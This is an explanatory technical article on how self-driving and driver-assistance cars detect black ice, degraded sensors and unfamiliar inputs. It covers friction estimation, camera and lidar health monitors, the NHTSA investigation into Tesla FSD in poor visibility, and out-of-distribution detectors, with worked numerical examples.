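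Other sensors have different weaknesses. Thermal cameras measure surface temperature but cannot tell a frozen road from one that is merely cold. Polarisation sensors measure how reflection changes the orientation of light waves, but water and ice bend light almost equally, so the sensor needs a very precise mounting angle. Radar can also detect differences between surfaces, though Ma and colleagues found that this work was still almost entirely experimental.

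### Predicting ice from temperature and weather

Black ice needs moisture and a surface below freezing. Bridge decks freeze more often than other roads because air cools them from above and below, as *A Novel Concrete-Based Sensor for Detection of Ice and Water* explains. A car can measure the air temperature, but on a clear night the road may be several degrees colder. Road weather models calculate the surface temperature from weather data. They can also forecast it, so they can warn of ice further ahead than any other method. The commercial service Xweather, for example, estimates the probability of water, snow and ice on paved public roads. It updates every 15 minutes and predicts two hours ahead.

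In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* (SAE International, 2023), David Almkvist and colleagues examined whether a road weather model could keep self-driving cars from leaving their ODD unnecessarily. They compared the model with a car's air-temperature sensor as indicators of road surface temperature, using data from roadside weather stations and from vehicles that recorded air temperature and road condition.

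They compared the methods by AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case (presumably a road below freezing) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.985, compared with 0.917 for the air-temperature sensor, and detected 94 percent of positive cases, compared with the sensor's 67 percent.

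These figures are about temperature, not ice. Even a perfect score would not establish whether the bridge is icy, because salt keeps water liquid below 0 °C. The vehicles in the study often measured wet or moist roads at such temperatures.

Almkvist and colleagues calculated how well a car could detect slipperiness with a dashboard camera and an air-temperature sensor, without the weather model. They estimated that it would detect 93 percent of slippery occasions, with a rate of false warnings as high as 73 percent. The abstract does not define that rate. If it means that 73 percent of warnings are false, 27 in 100 are genuine. If it means that 73 percent of safe occasions trigger a warning, the share of genuine warnings depends on how rare ice is. With 50 slippery occasions in 1,000, for example, the car would give about 47 correct warnings and 694 false ones, so only about 6 in 100 would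 be genuine. On either reading, a car that pulled over at every warning would usually be stopping when the road was safe.

### Reports from other cars and the roadside

A car that has just crossed a bridge can provide a measurement of that bridge's surface, which a forecast lacks. In Utah, a warning application combines weather station data with data from connected vehicles and sends messages to oncoming vehicles, according to the Mountain-Plains Consortium (2022). Waymo says that each of its cars gathers data on road conditions and shares them with the rest of the fleet in the city. Such reports can reach a car kilometres before the ice. The Wyoming Department of Transportation gives early warning as a reason for roadside detection too, since a sensor on the car itself gives only a few seconds' warning.

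A weather station usually measures a single spot, but road authorities can choose a useful one. *Preventing Black Ice Caused by Freezing Rain and Frost* notes that Canada concentrates its monitoring on places such as bridges and tunnel entrances. Cameras could cover some of the gaps between stations. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) trained a neural network to predict friction from Finland's roadside camera images, using nearby optical friction sensors as the reference.

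Software can also estimate friction more accurately from a recorded drive than from a live one, because it can use data from after each moment as well as before. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients* uses only the moments when slip exceeded 0.15, when the tyres were at their limit, and estimates friction at each by dividing the tyre force by the load. It then fits a smooth curve to these estimates along the route, with an uncertainty at every point. In simulation, the average error was 0.05, half that of the best live estimator. The stated uncertainty was also reasonable. The band that should have contained the true friction 68 percent of the time contained it 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for two simpler live estimators.

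An average error of 0.05 is still half the frozen deck's friction coefficient. The curve was also less accurate where the surface changed, as it does at the edge of a bridge. A careful driver supplies almost no data to such a map. If a car crosses the ice without braking, its report can establish only that μ is above some low value, and software that treats the smooth crossing as evidence of good grip will mislead the next car. Reports also go out of date, since a deck that was wet at six o'clock may be frozen by seven, and the first car to cross after that has no report of the ice.

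### From several clues to one distribution

None of these methods can determine on its own whether the deck is icy, but the car can combine them. The result should be a probability distribution over μ, which assigns a probability to each range of possible values, because a single best estimate would hide the possibility of ice.

Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues (2025), in *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation*, compute such a distribution for each part of the road in a camera image. Their network gives a probability P(c) for each surface type c: dry, wet, snowy, icy or slushy. The training data supply a distribution of grip for each type, q_c(μ). The combined distribution is the weighted sum

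p(μ) = Σ P(c) · q_c(μ).

They focus on the 5th percentile, the value that the true grip should exceed 95 percent of the time. On test images from the same 37 hours of Finnish driving as the training data, the true grip exceeded it 97 percent of the time. They also tested the method on three drives on other days and roads. On a wet and slushy drive, the figure was 98 percent, compared with 68 to 83 percent for four standard methods that predict grip directly. On a dark drive in falling snow, it dropped to 89 percent, and one of the standard methods did better. The method's drawback is that its ranges were often much wider than necessary.

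Maanpää and colleagues took their true grip values from an optical road sensor rather than braking tests. They say the sensor's accuracy and most of their own errors are around 0.1, which they consider good enough for automated driving. An error of that size is too large for the frozen deck, where μ itself is only 0.1.

The same formula works when the probabilities come from several sources. In an invented example, a road weather model gives the deck a 20 percent chance of having black ice and an 80 percent chance of being only wet. The camera then labels it "wet". From past tests, the developer expects that label on 95 percent of wet decks but also on 70 percent of decks with black ice. Bayes' rule multiplies the two probabilities for each condition and rescales the products so that they add to 1.

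| | Wet | Black ice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the weather model | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance that the camera labels it "wet" | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Probability after the camera image | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The camera's label barely changes the estimated chance of ice, because it usually gives black ice the same label. A third source would add another row to multiply, provided it doesn't share the camera's trouble detecting black ice.

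Now suppose μ is around 0.7 if the deck is wet and around 0.1 if it is icy, with a mean of about 0.6. The mean gives a braking distance of 16 m from 50 km/h, but the real distance is about 14 m if the deck is wet and about 98 m if it is icy. The van is 60 m away, so a car that relies on the mean has a 16 percent chance of hitting it. Using the mean also underestimates the average braking distance, which is 27 m here, because braking distance grows with 1/μ. All the danger comes from the low values of μ, and the 5th percentile, at just under 0.1, falls among them.

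A fixed percentile can also miss the ice. Suppose another car braked on the deck 20 minutes ago, hard enough to rule out ice at the time, and the weather model gives a 5 percent chance that the deck has frozen since. The camera's "wet" label lowers the chance of black ice to just under 4 percent, or about one such crossing in 27. Because that is less than 5 percent, the 5th percentile now rises from 0.1 to about 0.5, the bottom of the range for wet roads.

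## How can a car notice that its own sensors have degraded?

The camera's "wet" label is useful evidence about the bridge only if the camera has a clear view. If frost has spread over the lens, the car should give the label less weight and stop relying on a lidar range measured with a clean window. Because an iced lidar can pass its electronic self-tests, the car has to judge each sensor by the data it delivers. Software that does this is called a sensor-health monitor. It is a kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks whether the assumptions behind the car's safety still hold while the car is driving.

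### Signs of a degraded sensor

Blur reduces the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and fog reduces contrast across the image. Software can measure both effects from a single image, but the measurements also depend on the scene. A clean camera facing a snow-covered field produces a smooth, pale image too. Movement helps distinguish a blocked lens from a plain scene, because the road and parked cars shift across the image as the car drives, while a lump of snow on the lens stays at the same pixels.

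Standard image-quality scores have another weakness. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, points out that they rate how good an image looks, not whether a car can drive by it. A hazy image may still show every vehicle, while a small blob that hides a pedestrian hardly changes the score. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.)

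Even an empty road returns lidar echoes. If the lidar sits 2 m above flat ground, a beam pointing 5° downwards hits the asphalt 23 m ahead, and the monitor can count how many of these expected echoes arrive. On the frozen bridge, echoes can go missing because ice on the lidar's window blocks the beam or because smooth ice on the deck reflects it away from the car. Ice on the window blocks the same directions in every scan, whereas a gap caused by the deck gets closer as the car drives forward.

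Landmarks on a stored map show how far a sensor can detect things. If the lidar usually picks up road signs at 150 m but today finds them only at 60 m, its range has shrunk, and the strength of the echoes can show why. Compared with a clear day and a clean window, the echo from a sign at distance r keeps this share of its energy:

T² · e^(−2σr),

where T is the share of the light that passes through the window in each direction and σ is the extinction coefficient of the air. Ice on the window weakens every echo by the same factor, while fog weakens distant echoes more. Suppose a sign at 30 m returns 31 percent of its usual energy and a sign at 90 m returns 12 percent. Solving the two equations gives T² = 0.5 and σ = 0.0079 per metre. The window is therefore removing half the energy, which a heater can fix, and visibility is about 500 m, which it can't.

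This calculation fails if snow sticks to the signs. Road signs are also made to reflect light, so a lidar may detect them from much farther away than it would detect a dark van.

A car can also compare its sensors' readings. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle 60 m ahead that the camera and lidar do not. The radar may have picked up a bridge railing, or wet snow may have covered the other two sensors. In the second case, a majority vote would wrongly dismiss the obstacle. Aher adds that such checks detect degradation late, because sensors begin to disagree only after one has lost information.

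The perception model's output gives another clue. Its confidence scores tend to fall as the image gets worse, and objects may flicker in and out of its list. But the scores can also stay high, and the model gives them only for objects it has found, so a van that drops off the list no longer has a low score to signal the problem.

### An empty road or a blinded sensor

When a sensor detects nothing, the road may be empty or the sensor may be blind. The perception software receives the same empty list in both cases.

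An empty list of detected objects is only weak evidence that the lidar is blind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance that the lidar is blind and that the road ahead is empty 95 percent of the time. A working lidar then reports nothing about 95 percent of the time, and a blind one always reports nothing. By Bayes' rule, an empty list raises the chance of blindness only from 1 to 1.05 percent.

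Suppose the map shows a road sign ahead. A working lidar detects it 98 percent of the time, and a blind one appears to detect it 5 percent of the time because of stray echoes. If the lidar misses the sign, the chance that it is blind rises from 1 to 32 percent. If it misses a second sign, the chance rises to 96 percent. The second figure assumes that the two misses are independent, which they wouldn't be if one lorry hid both signs.

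The sign helps because the car has evidence of it that doesn't come from the lidar. Other references work the same way, but each has its own weakness.

| Reference | What a working sensor should detect | What can mislead the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Lidar echoes from nearby asphalt | Water and smooth ice return few echoes |
| Mapped signs and poles | Objects at known positions | Snow or traffic hides them, or the map is out of date |
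| The car's own bonnet | A fixed shape at the edge of the image | It can be sharp while fog hides the road ahead |
| A different kind of sensor | Objects that both sensors can detect | The same storm impairs both |
| Roadside visibility meter | Objects within the reported visibility | Fog is patchy, and the meter can't detect dirt on the car |

On an empty rural road without mapped landmarks, the monitor may have only the road surface to check the sensor against. It then can't rule out that the sensor is blind at longer range, so the planner should treat the distance beyond the last confirmed echo as unknown rather than free.

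### A camera monitor trained on damaged images

Aher built a monitor that estimates the condition of a camera from a single image and is meant to warn before the object detector fails. It covers twelve kinds of damage, including fog, rain, snow, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens. A neural network estimates the severity s of each kind from 0 to 1, and a formula combines the twelve values into a health score:

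H = (1 − s₁)^a₁ · (1 − s₂)^a₂ · … · (1 − s₁₂)^a₁₂.

The exponents reflect how dangerous Aher considers each kind of damage, from 0.76 for image compression to 1.84 for a blocked lens. A score of at least 0.9 counts as healthy, a score below 0.6 as critical, and anything in between as degraded. Fog of severity 0.3 gives 0.7^1.30 = 0.63, which is degraded, while a lens blockage of the same severity gives 0.52, which is critical. Because the formula multiplies, a completely blocked lens brings the score to 0. An equal average of the twelve kinds of damage would still give 0.92, which counts as healthy.

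Real driving images rarely come with severity labels, so Aher made training data by damaging clean images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. The software added one or two kinds of damage at a known severity and left some images clean. For fog, it estimated the distance to each part of the scene and faded distant parts more. The network also learned to map the unreliable parts of each image. Averaging this map over a detected object gives that object a reliability value, but an object the detector missed gets no value.

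To test the monitor, Aher increased the severity of each kind of damage in steps of 0.1 and ran YOLOv8n, a small general-purpose object detector, on the same images. The monitor warned when H fell below 0.8, and the detector counted as failing when its average precision had dropped by 20 percent. The detector failed under seven of the twelve kinds of damage, and the warning always came first. It came 0.7 earlier on the severity scale for snow, 0.5 for fog and for a blocked lens, 0.3 for rain, and only 0.1 for motion blur.

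Aher compared the monitor with simpler signals. The table includes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images.

| Signal | Correlation with the detector's precision | Average lead before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three image-quality scores | 0.59–0.73 | None |
| Detector confidence | 0.90 | None |
| OOD score | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Aher's health score | 0.95 | 0.47 |

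The most useful result here is that detector confidence followed precision closely but gave no advance warning, so a car that relied on it would register the problem only after detection had worsened. The comparison somewhat favours the new monitor, though, because its 0.95 covers only the kinds of damage that made the detector fail, and the simpler signals might have warned earlier with individually tuned thresholds.

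The monitor also gave warnings for all twelve kinds of damage, including the five under which the detector never failed. Some caution is reasonable, but a car that slows down for harmless noise will soon annoy its passengers. Aher also gives no false-alarm rate for clean images. The detector never failed under glare, but Aher's artificial glare may have been too mild, since low sun was among the conditions that reduced stop-sign recognition most in the study by Vassilev and colleagues.

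There is little evidence from real weather. On DAWN, a set of real bad-weather photographs it wasn't trained on, the monitor distinguished fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2 percent. This test didn't check whether the monitor's health score is right. Aher acknowledges this and calls for recordings that measure visibility, dirt on the lens and detection performance together. The monitor also judges each image separately, so it can't use the fact that snow on a lens stays in place from one image to the next.

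### From onset to response

The warning time that a lead on the severity scale gives depends on how quickly the sensor degrades. In Aksoy's recording, wet snow took 8.5 seconds to visibly degrade the lidar. If snow covered a lens at a steady rate over the same period, a lead of 0.5 would give about four seconds of warning. If the car rounds a bend into low sun, the image may go from clear to useless almost at once, leaving no warning time.

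A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one clean image in 10,000 will raise an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged images in a row before raising an alarm prevents many of these but delays every real warning.

Suppose a car with a driver-assistance system is travelling at 90 km/h on a dry road (μ = 0.8) when low sun blinds its cameras. A stationary car is 150 m ahead, and the driver is relying on the system to alert them. The times before braking are invented.

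| Step | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises the glare | 2.0 s | 50 m |
| The system alerts the driver | 0.4 s | 10 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and brakes | 2.6 s | 65 m |
| The car brakes to a stop | 3.2 s | 40 m |

The total is 165 m, so the car hits the stationary car at about 55 km/h. It covers most of the distance before anyone brakes. An ADS that applied full braking half a second after recognising the glare would stop within about 103 m.

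Even an ADS needs an early warning before the frozen bridge. With a lidar range of 60 m, the car has to slow from 50 to 37 km/h before it reaches the deck. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² takes 44 m. The car travels another 35 m during the two seconds it needs to recognise the iced lidar and the half second it needs to respond. If the lidar loses its range less than about 80 m before the bridge, gentle braking starts too late.

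### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

The best public evidence on such warnings in ordinary traffic comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

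On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to the closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This resembles the empty-scene problem, because if the monitor misses the glare, the driver has no reason to distrust a display that shows no car.

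The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

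NHTSA opened the new stage of the case with a 2026 document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. It extends the case to about 3.2 million cars and adds six more incidents that may be related. In it, NHTSA is concerned about the updated detection software as well as the original.

Nine crashes can't give a failure rate because NHTSA didn't also count the drives on which FSD recognised glare and alerted the driver in time. The number of crashes may also be higher than nine, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labels that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

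On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, and the answers to many of them would help fill these gaps. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, counts of correct and false detections by two versions of the failsafe software, and the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

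In one request, NHTSA divides the timing into much the same steps as the example above. It asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, to decide whether to stay engaged, and to alert the driver. It also asks how long after the alert FSD disengages, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Without a sound, the drivers who most need the alert, those looking away from the display, can easily miss it.

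NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but it doesn't reveal the document's conclusions. In another request, NHTSA asks whether 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk are accurate, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

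That claim is the part of the case most relevant to winter driving, but NHTSA names glare, fog and airborne dust, not snow or an iced lens. The case also concerns alerts to a human driver, so it applies less directly to driverless cars. It is still important because detection software on cars in everyday use apparently missed common conditions, and a driverless car that missed them would have nobody to take over.

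Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the individual crashes, false braking and "Radar Saves Us", but not for the questions about timing. As of early December 2026, no reply from Tesla, recall, or decision to close the case appears to be public. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The agency has therefore raised serious concerns but has not made a final finding that FSD is defective.

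## How can a car recognise conditions unlike its training data?

A clean camera can deliver a sharp image of something that was never in the training data, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. A sensor-health monitor detects no fault because every sensor works, but the perception network's output may be useless. To catch such cases, developers add another kind of runtime monitor, which compares each input with the network's training data.

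### Where the training data end

Training images are a sample of everything a developer's cameras might have recorded on certain roads in certain conditions. A probability distribution, p(x), describes this larger collection and is high for common types of image x and low for rare ones. An input is in-distribution if it comes from p(x) and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

This definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down p(x) for street scenes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem by brightening photographs in steps. A network labelled 94 percent of the originals correctly, then 80, 55 and 38 percent as the brightness increased, but there is no clear step at which the photographs become OOD. Researchers usually just count test images from the training dataset as in-distribution and images from another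 source as OOD.

An OOD input can still lie within the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field, gives traffic signs as an example. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. Similarly, a developer can include snow in the ODD but have little snow in the training data.

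### Fog, a sofa and black ice

Let x be the image and y the right answer, which may be a label or an action. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several ways in which driving data can differ from training data, three of which matter here.

| Situation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The images, p(x), but not the right answer for a given image, p(y given x) | A van in fog is still a van |
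| New kind of object | The set of labels needed | The network has no label for a sofa |
| Concept shift | The right answer, p(y given x), but not the images | A deck that looks wet is icy, so the safe speed is lower |

Hodge and colleagues define concept shift for labels, but the definition fits the frozen bridge if y is the right speed. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning, in which software learns actions by trial and error. It separates "sensory" anomalies, which change only the observations, from "semantic" ones, which change how the environment responds to an action. Hodge and colleagues give a change in tyre friction as an example of a semantic anomaly. Image researchers use "semantic shift" differently, to mean the appearance of new kinds of object.

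Any out-of-distribution detector that uses only the camera can miss black ice. It calculates a score from the image and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. If a wet bridge deck and an icy one produce the same image, they get the same score, whatever the method and however much data the developer collects. A detector that raises false alarms on 5 percent of wet decks will therefore flag only 5 percent of icy decks that look just like them. A good detector should rate the image as normal, because the training data contain plenty of damp roads.

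Some ice looks slightly different from water, so a camera can sometimes help distinguish them. When they look the same, the car needs other information, such as the road temperature or its own movement.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

The simplest detectors use numbers the network already produces. A classifier computes a raw score z, called a logit, for each label. It then turns the logits into probabilities by computing e^z for each label and dividing each result by the sum of them all. These detectors raise an alarm if the largest probability is low.

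Suppose a road-surface classifier gives logits of 2, 6 and 1 for dry, wet and snow, so "wet" gets a probability of 98 percent. On an unfamiliar surface, all three logits might drop by 3, to −1, 3 and −2. "Wet" would still get 98 percent, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. The energy score uses ln(Σe^z), which also depends on their overall level and would fall from 6.0 to 3.0. Both the probability and the energy score take almost no extra computing, but they rely on the outputs of the same network whose answer is in doubt.

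### Distance, density and reconstruction

Before its final step, a network condenses an image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the training images. A simple version works like this:

1. Run the training images through the network, and compute the mean m and standard deviation s of each feature.
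2. Compute the features f of the new image.
3. Compute the distance d = √[((f₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((f₂ − m₂)/s₂)² + …].
4. Raise an alarm if d exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95 percent of familiar images stay below.

This is the Mahalanobis distance for features that are not correlated. The full version also takes correlations into account.

For example, suppose the only two features are brightness (mean 50, standard deviation 10) and the number of edges (mean 20, standard deviation 2). A foggy image has brightness 60 and 12 edges, so d = √(1² + 4²) = 4.1. A sunny image has brightness 70 and 20 edges, so d = 2.0. If both features follow a bell curve, 95 percent of familiar images have a distance below about 2.4, and an alarm set at that threshold is triggered only by the foggy image. Without dividing by s, the sunny image would be farther away (20) than the foggy one (13).

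Density methods model the whole distribution of training features, because a single centre only crudely describes data from both motorways and narrow streets. A Gaussian mixture represents the distribution as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, while a normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns it into a single bell-shaped one. The detector raises an alarm when a new input's features fall where the estimated density is low.

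Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on familiar images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. An image's unfamiliarity score is the average squared difference between its original and rebuilt pixels. Hodge and colleagues report that this score is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution. An unfamiliar foggy street may also get a low score, because most of the image is smooth and grey and therefore easy to rebuild.

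### Checks over time and between sensors

Ice changes how the car moves, so a detector can look for it by predicting the car's motion over the next few moments and comparing the prediction with what happens. Suppose the car brakes to slow down at 2 m/s², but the road's friction coefficient is only 0.1. After half a second, the car should be 1 m/s slower, but it has lost only about 0.5 m/s. After a tenth of a second, the difference is just 0.1 m/s, which measurement noise may hide. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) found the same trade-off in its benchmarks. How far ahead a detector predicts affects both which changes it can catch and how late it catches them.

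The detector also has to account for the car's actions. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such detectors, includes one in which the environment behaves abnormally only when the software takes a particular action. The anomalies come and go unless the detector includes the action, which makes the signal consistent. Black ice is similar, since it has little effect until the car brakes, accelerates or turns. Like any measurement through the tyres, this check works only once the car is on the ice.

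Combining sensors can give an earlier warning. A damp-looking road and a road temperature of −3 °C are each ordinary. If the training data contain few cases of both together, a detector that receives the image and the temperature can flag the combination before the car reaches the bridge.

### Measuring a detector

A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Almkvist and colleagues used the same measure, which they called AUC. Here the OOD inputs are the positive cases, and 0.5 again means guessing.

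A car has to use one particular threshold, so the false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate is a more practical measure. The developer sets the threshold so that the detector catches, say, 95 percent of OOD inputs, then measures the share of familiar inputs that also trigger an alarm. Researchers often call this figure FPR95, but many use the name for the reverse measure. They set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. That share is a miss rate, and the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5 percent.

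*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the reversed version, and its results show why AUROC alone is not enough. One detector had an AUROC of 0.94 both on images with real objects on the road and on images with objects inserted by software. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it missed 23 percent of the images with real objects but 53 percent of those with inserted ones.

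### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good scores can give mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of hazardous situations, raises false alarms in 5 percent of safe ones, and 1 percent of situations are hazardous. In 10,000 situations, this gives:

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 95 | 495 | 590 |

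Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 percent, are genuine. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1 percent for half the alarms to be genuine.

A second detector with the same error rates could confirm each alarm. If the two detectors' errors were independent, 78 percent of confirmed alarms would be genuine, but the pair would catch only 90 percent of hazards. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when both use the same camera. Knowing the weather also helps, since 83 percent of the original detector's alarms would be genuine on a night when 20 percent of situations are hazardous.

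### Tests on driving images

Keser and colleagues tested whether large, general-purpose image networks could provide better features for OOD detection than the car's own perception network. Using four families of these networks, they modelled the features of familiar street scenes, mostly from Cityscapes, a public dataset of city streets. They measured how well the resulting detectors recognised unfamiliar scenes, and compared these detectors with older ones that used the outputs or internal values of a perception network trained on Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC of some of these detectors.

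| Detector | Real objects on the road | Inserted objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm, based on the network's gradients | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Keser and colleagues' best, a normalising flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score did no better than guessing. GradNorm was excellent on fog and rain but slightly worse than guessing on inserted objects, so a developer who tested it only on weather would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

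Real weather was harder for the best detector. Keser and colleagues used ACDC, a dataset of street images in clear and bad weather, and added some of its clear images to the familiar set so that the detector could not just react to a different dataset. With 5 percent false alarms, the detector missed between 2 and 8 percent of the images in fog, in snow and at night, but 35 percent of those in rain. The artificial rain had put drops on the lens, whereas the real images showed only a wet scene. The detector may also miss black ice, which looks like a wet road. It missed 36 percent of images with light artificial fog, but none with dense artificial fog.

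Results also vary between methods on the same data. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), a nearest-neighbour detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on images from Indian roads after training on Cityscapes, while another method, U3HS, scored 0.095. A value so far below 0.5 means that U3HS almost always rated the Indian images as more familiar than the Cityscapes ones.

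Hodge and colleagues found that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs still gives weak support to a safety argument. Few studies report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report its longest possible delay, which matters in a moving car. Detectors are also much better at recognising inputs that differ greatly from the training data than ones that differ subtly. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable targets for detection and false alarms before development, based on how they affect the whole vehicle. For a safety-critical system, they consider a low miss rate more important than a high AUROC, though too many false alarms would make the system too slow and cause its operators to lose trust in it.

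### The novelty that nobody tested

The most serious objection to OOD detection is that developers tune detectors on kinds of novelty they already know, although the detectors are meant to catch unknown ones. Even Keser and colleagues, whose method learns only from familiar images, use a few OOD images to set the threshold.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested this objection on 24 monitors, built from three image datasets, two networks and four detection methods. Each monitor was exposed to nine threats, including blur, changed brightness, deliberate attacks and new kinds of object. For each threat, the researchers set the alarm threshold twice, once using examples of that threat and once without them.

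The monitors performed best when Dang and colleagues used examples of the threat to set the threshold. Using the other eight threats did not make up for missing examples. When the researchers chose the best tuning method for each case, familiar images alone worked as well as the other eight threats or better. The images were small pictures of objects and house numbers, so the effect may differ in size in driving. But the result supports the objection, and it casts doubt on published scores for detectors tuned on the same type of novelty as the test.

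*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains why more testing cannot fully solve this. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate on familiar data, but no dataset represents everything a car might meet beyond that data. Developers can use the detection rate on a dataset of unfamiliar conditions to compare detectors, but not to predict how many unknown hazards a detector will catch. This means nobody can establish the 95 percent figure in the base-rate example for unknown hazards.

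### Detecting errors instead of novelty

One reply is that a monitor should look for wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network gets it wrong. Using two networks and 27 test sets, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. In most of the tests with new kinds of object, it still let through more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With blurred or brightened images, it rejected many that the network got right.

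A difference from the training data can also be irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling would be new to the robot, but it shouldn't stop it from working.

Keser and colleagues found some connection between how unfamiliar an image looks and how badly a perception network interprets it. They ranked images from Indian roads by how familiar they looked and kept only the most familiar quarter. The network's score for matching the true outlines of objects and surfaces rose from 44 to 49 out of 100. That gain is modest given that it required discarding three-quarters of the images, which a moving car could not do.

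Judging monitors by the errors they catch makes test results more relevant to safety, but the developer still needs examples of errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that depends less on such examples. The monitor checks whether the internal features that the network relies on for its task are present, and rejects the network's answer if they are missing. On the frozen bridge, though, a perception network might correctly identify the deck, the railing and the van. A monitor designed to catch the network's errors would then find none, unless the developer also counted a wrong friction estimate or an unsafe speed as an error.

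### Several monitors in layers

Different monitors may catch different failures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three in sequence on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against set limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checked four properties of the image, including its brightness and amount of edge detail. A third monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

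Without monitors, the network was wrong on about 20 of every 100 images. Each monitor alone caught 4 or 5 of these errors, and all three together caught 10, so they complemented each other. But together they also rejected 31 of the 80 images the network got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

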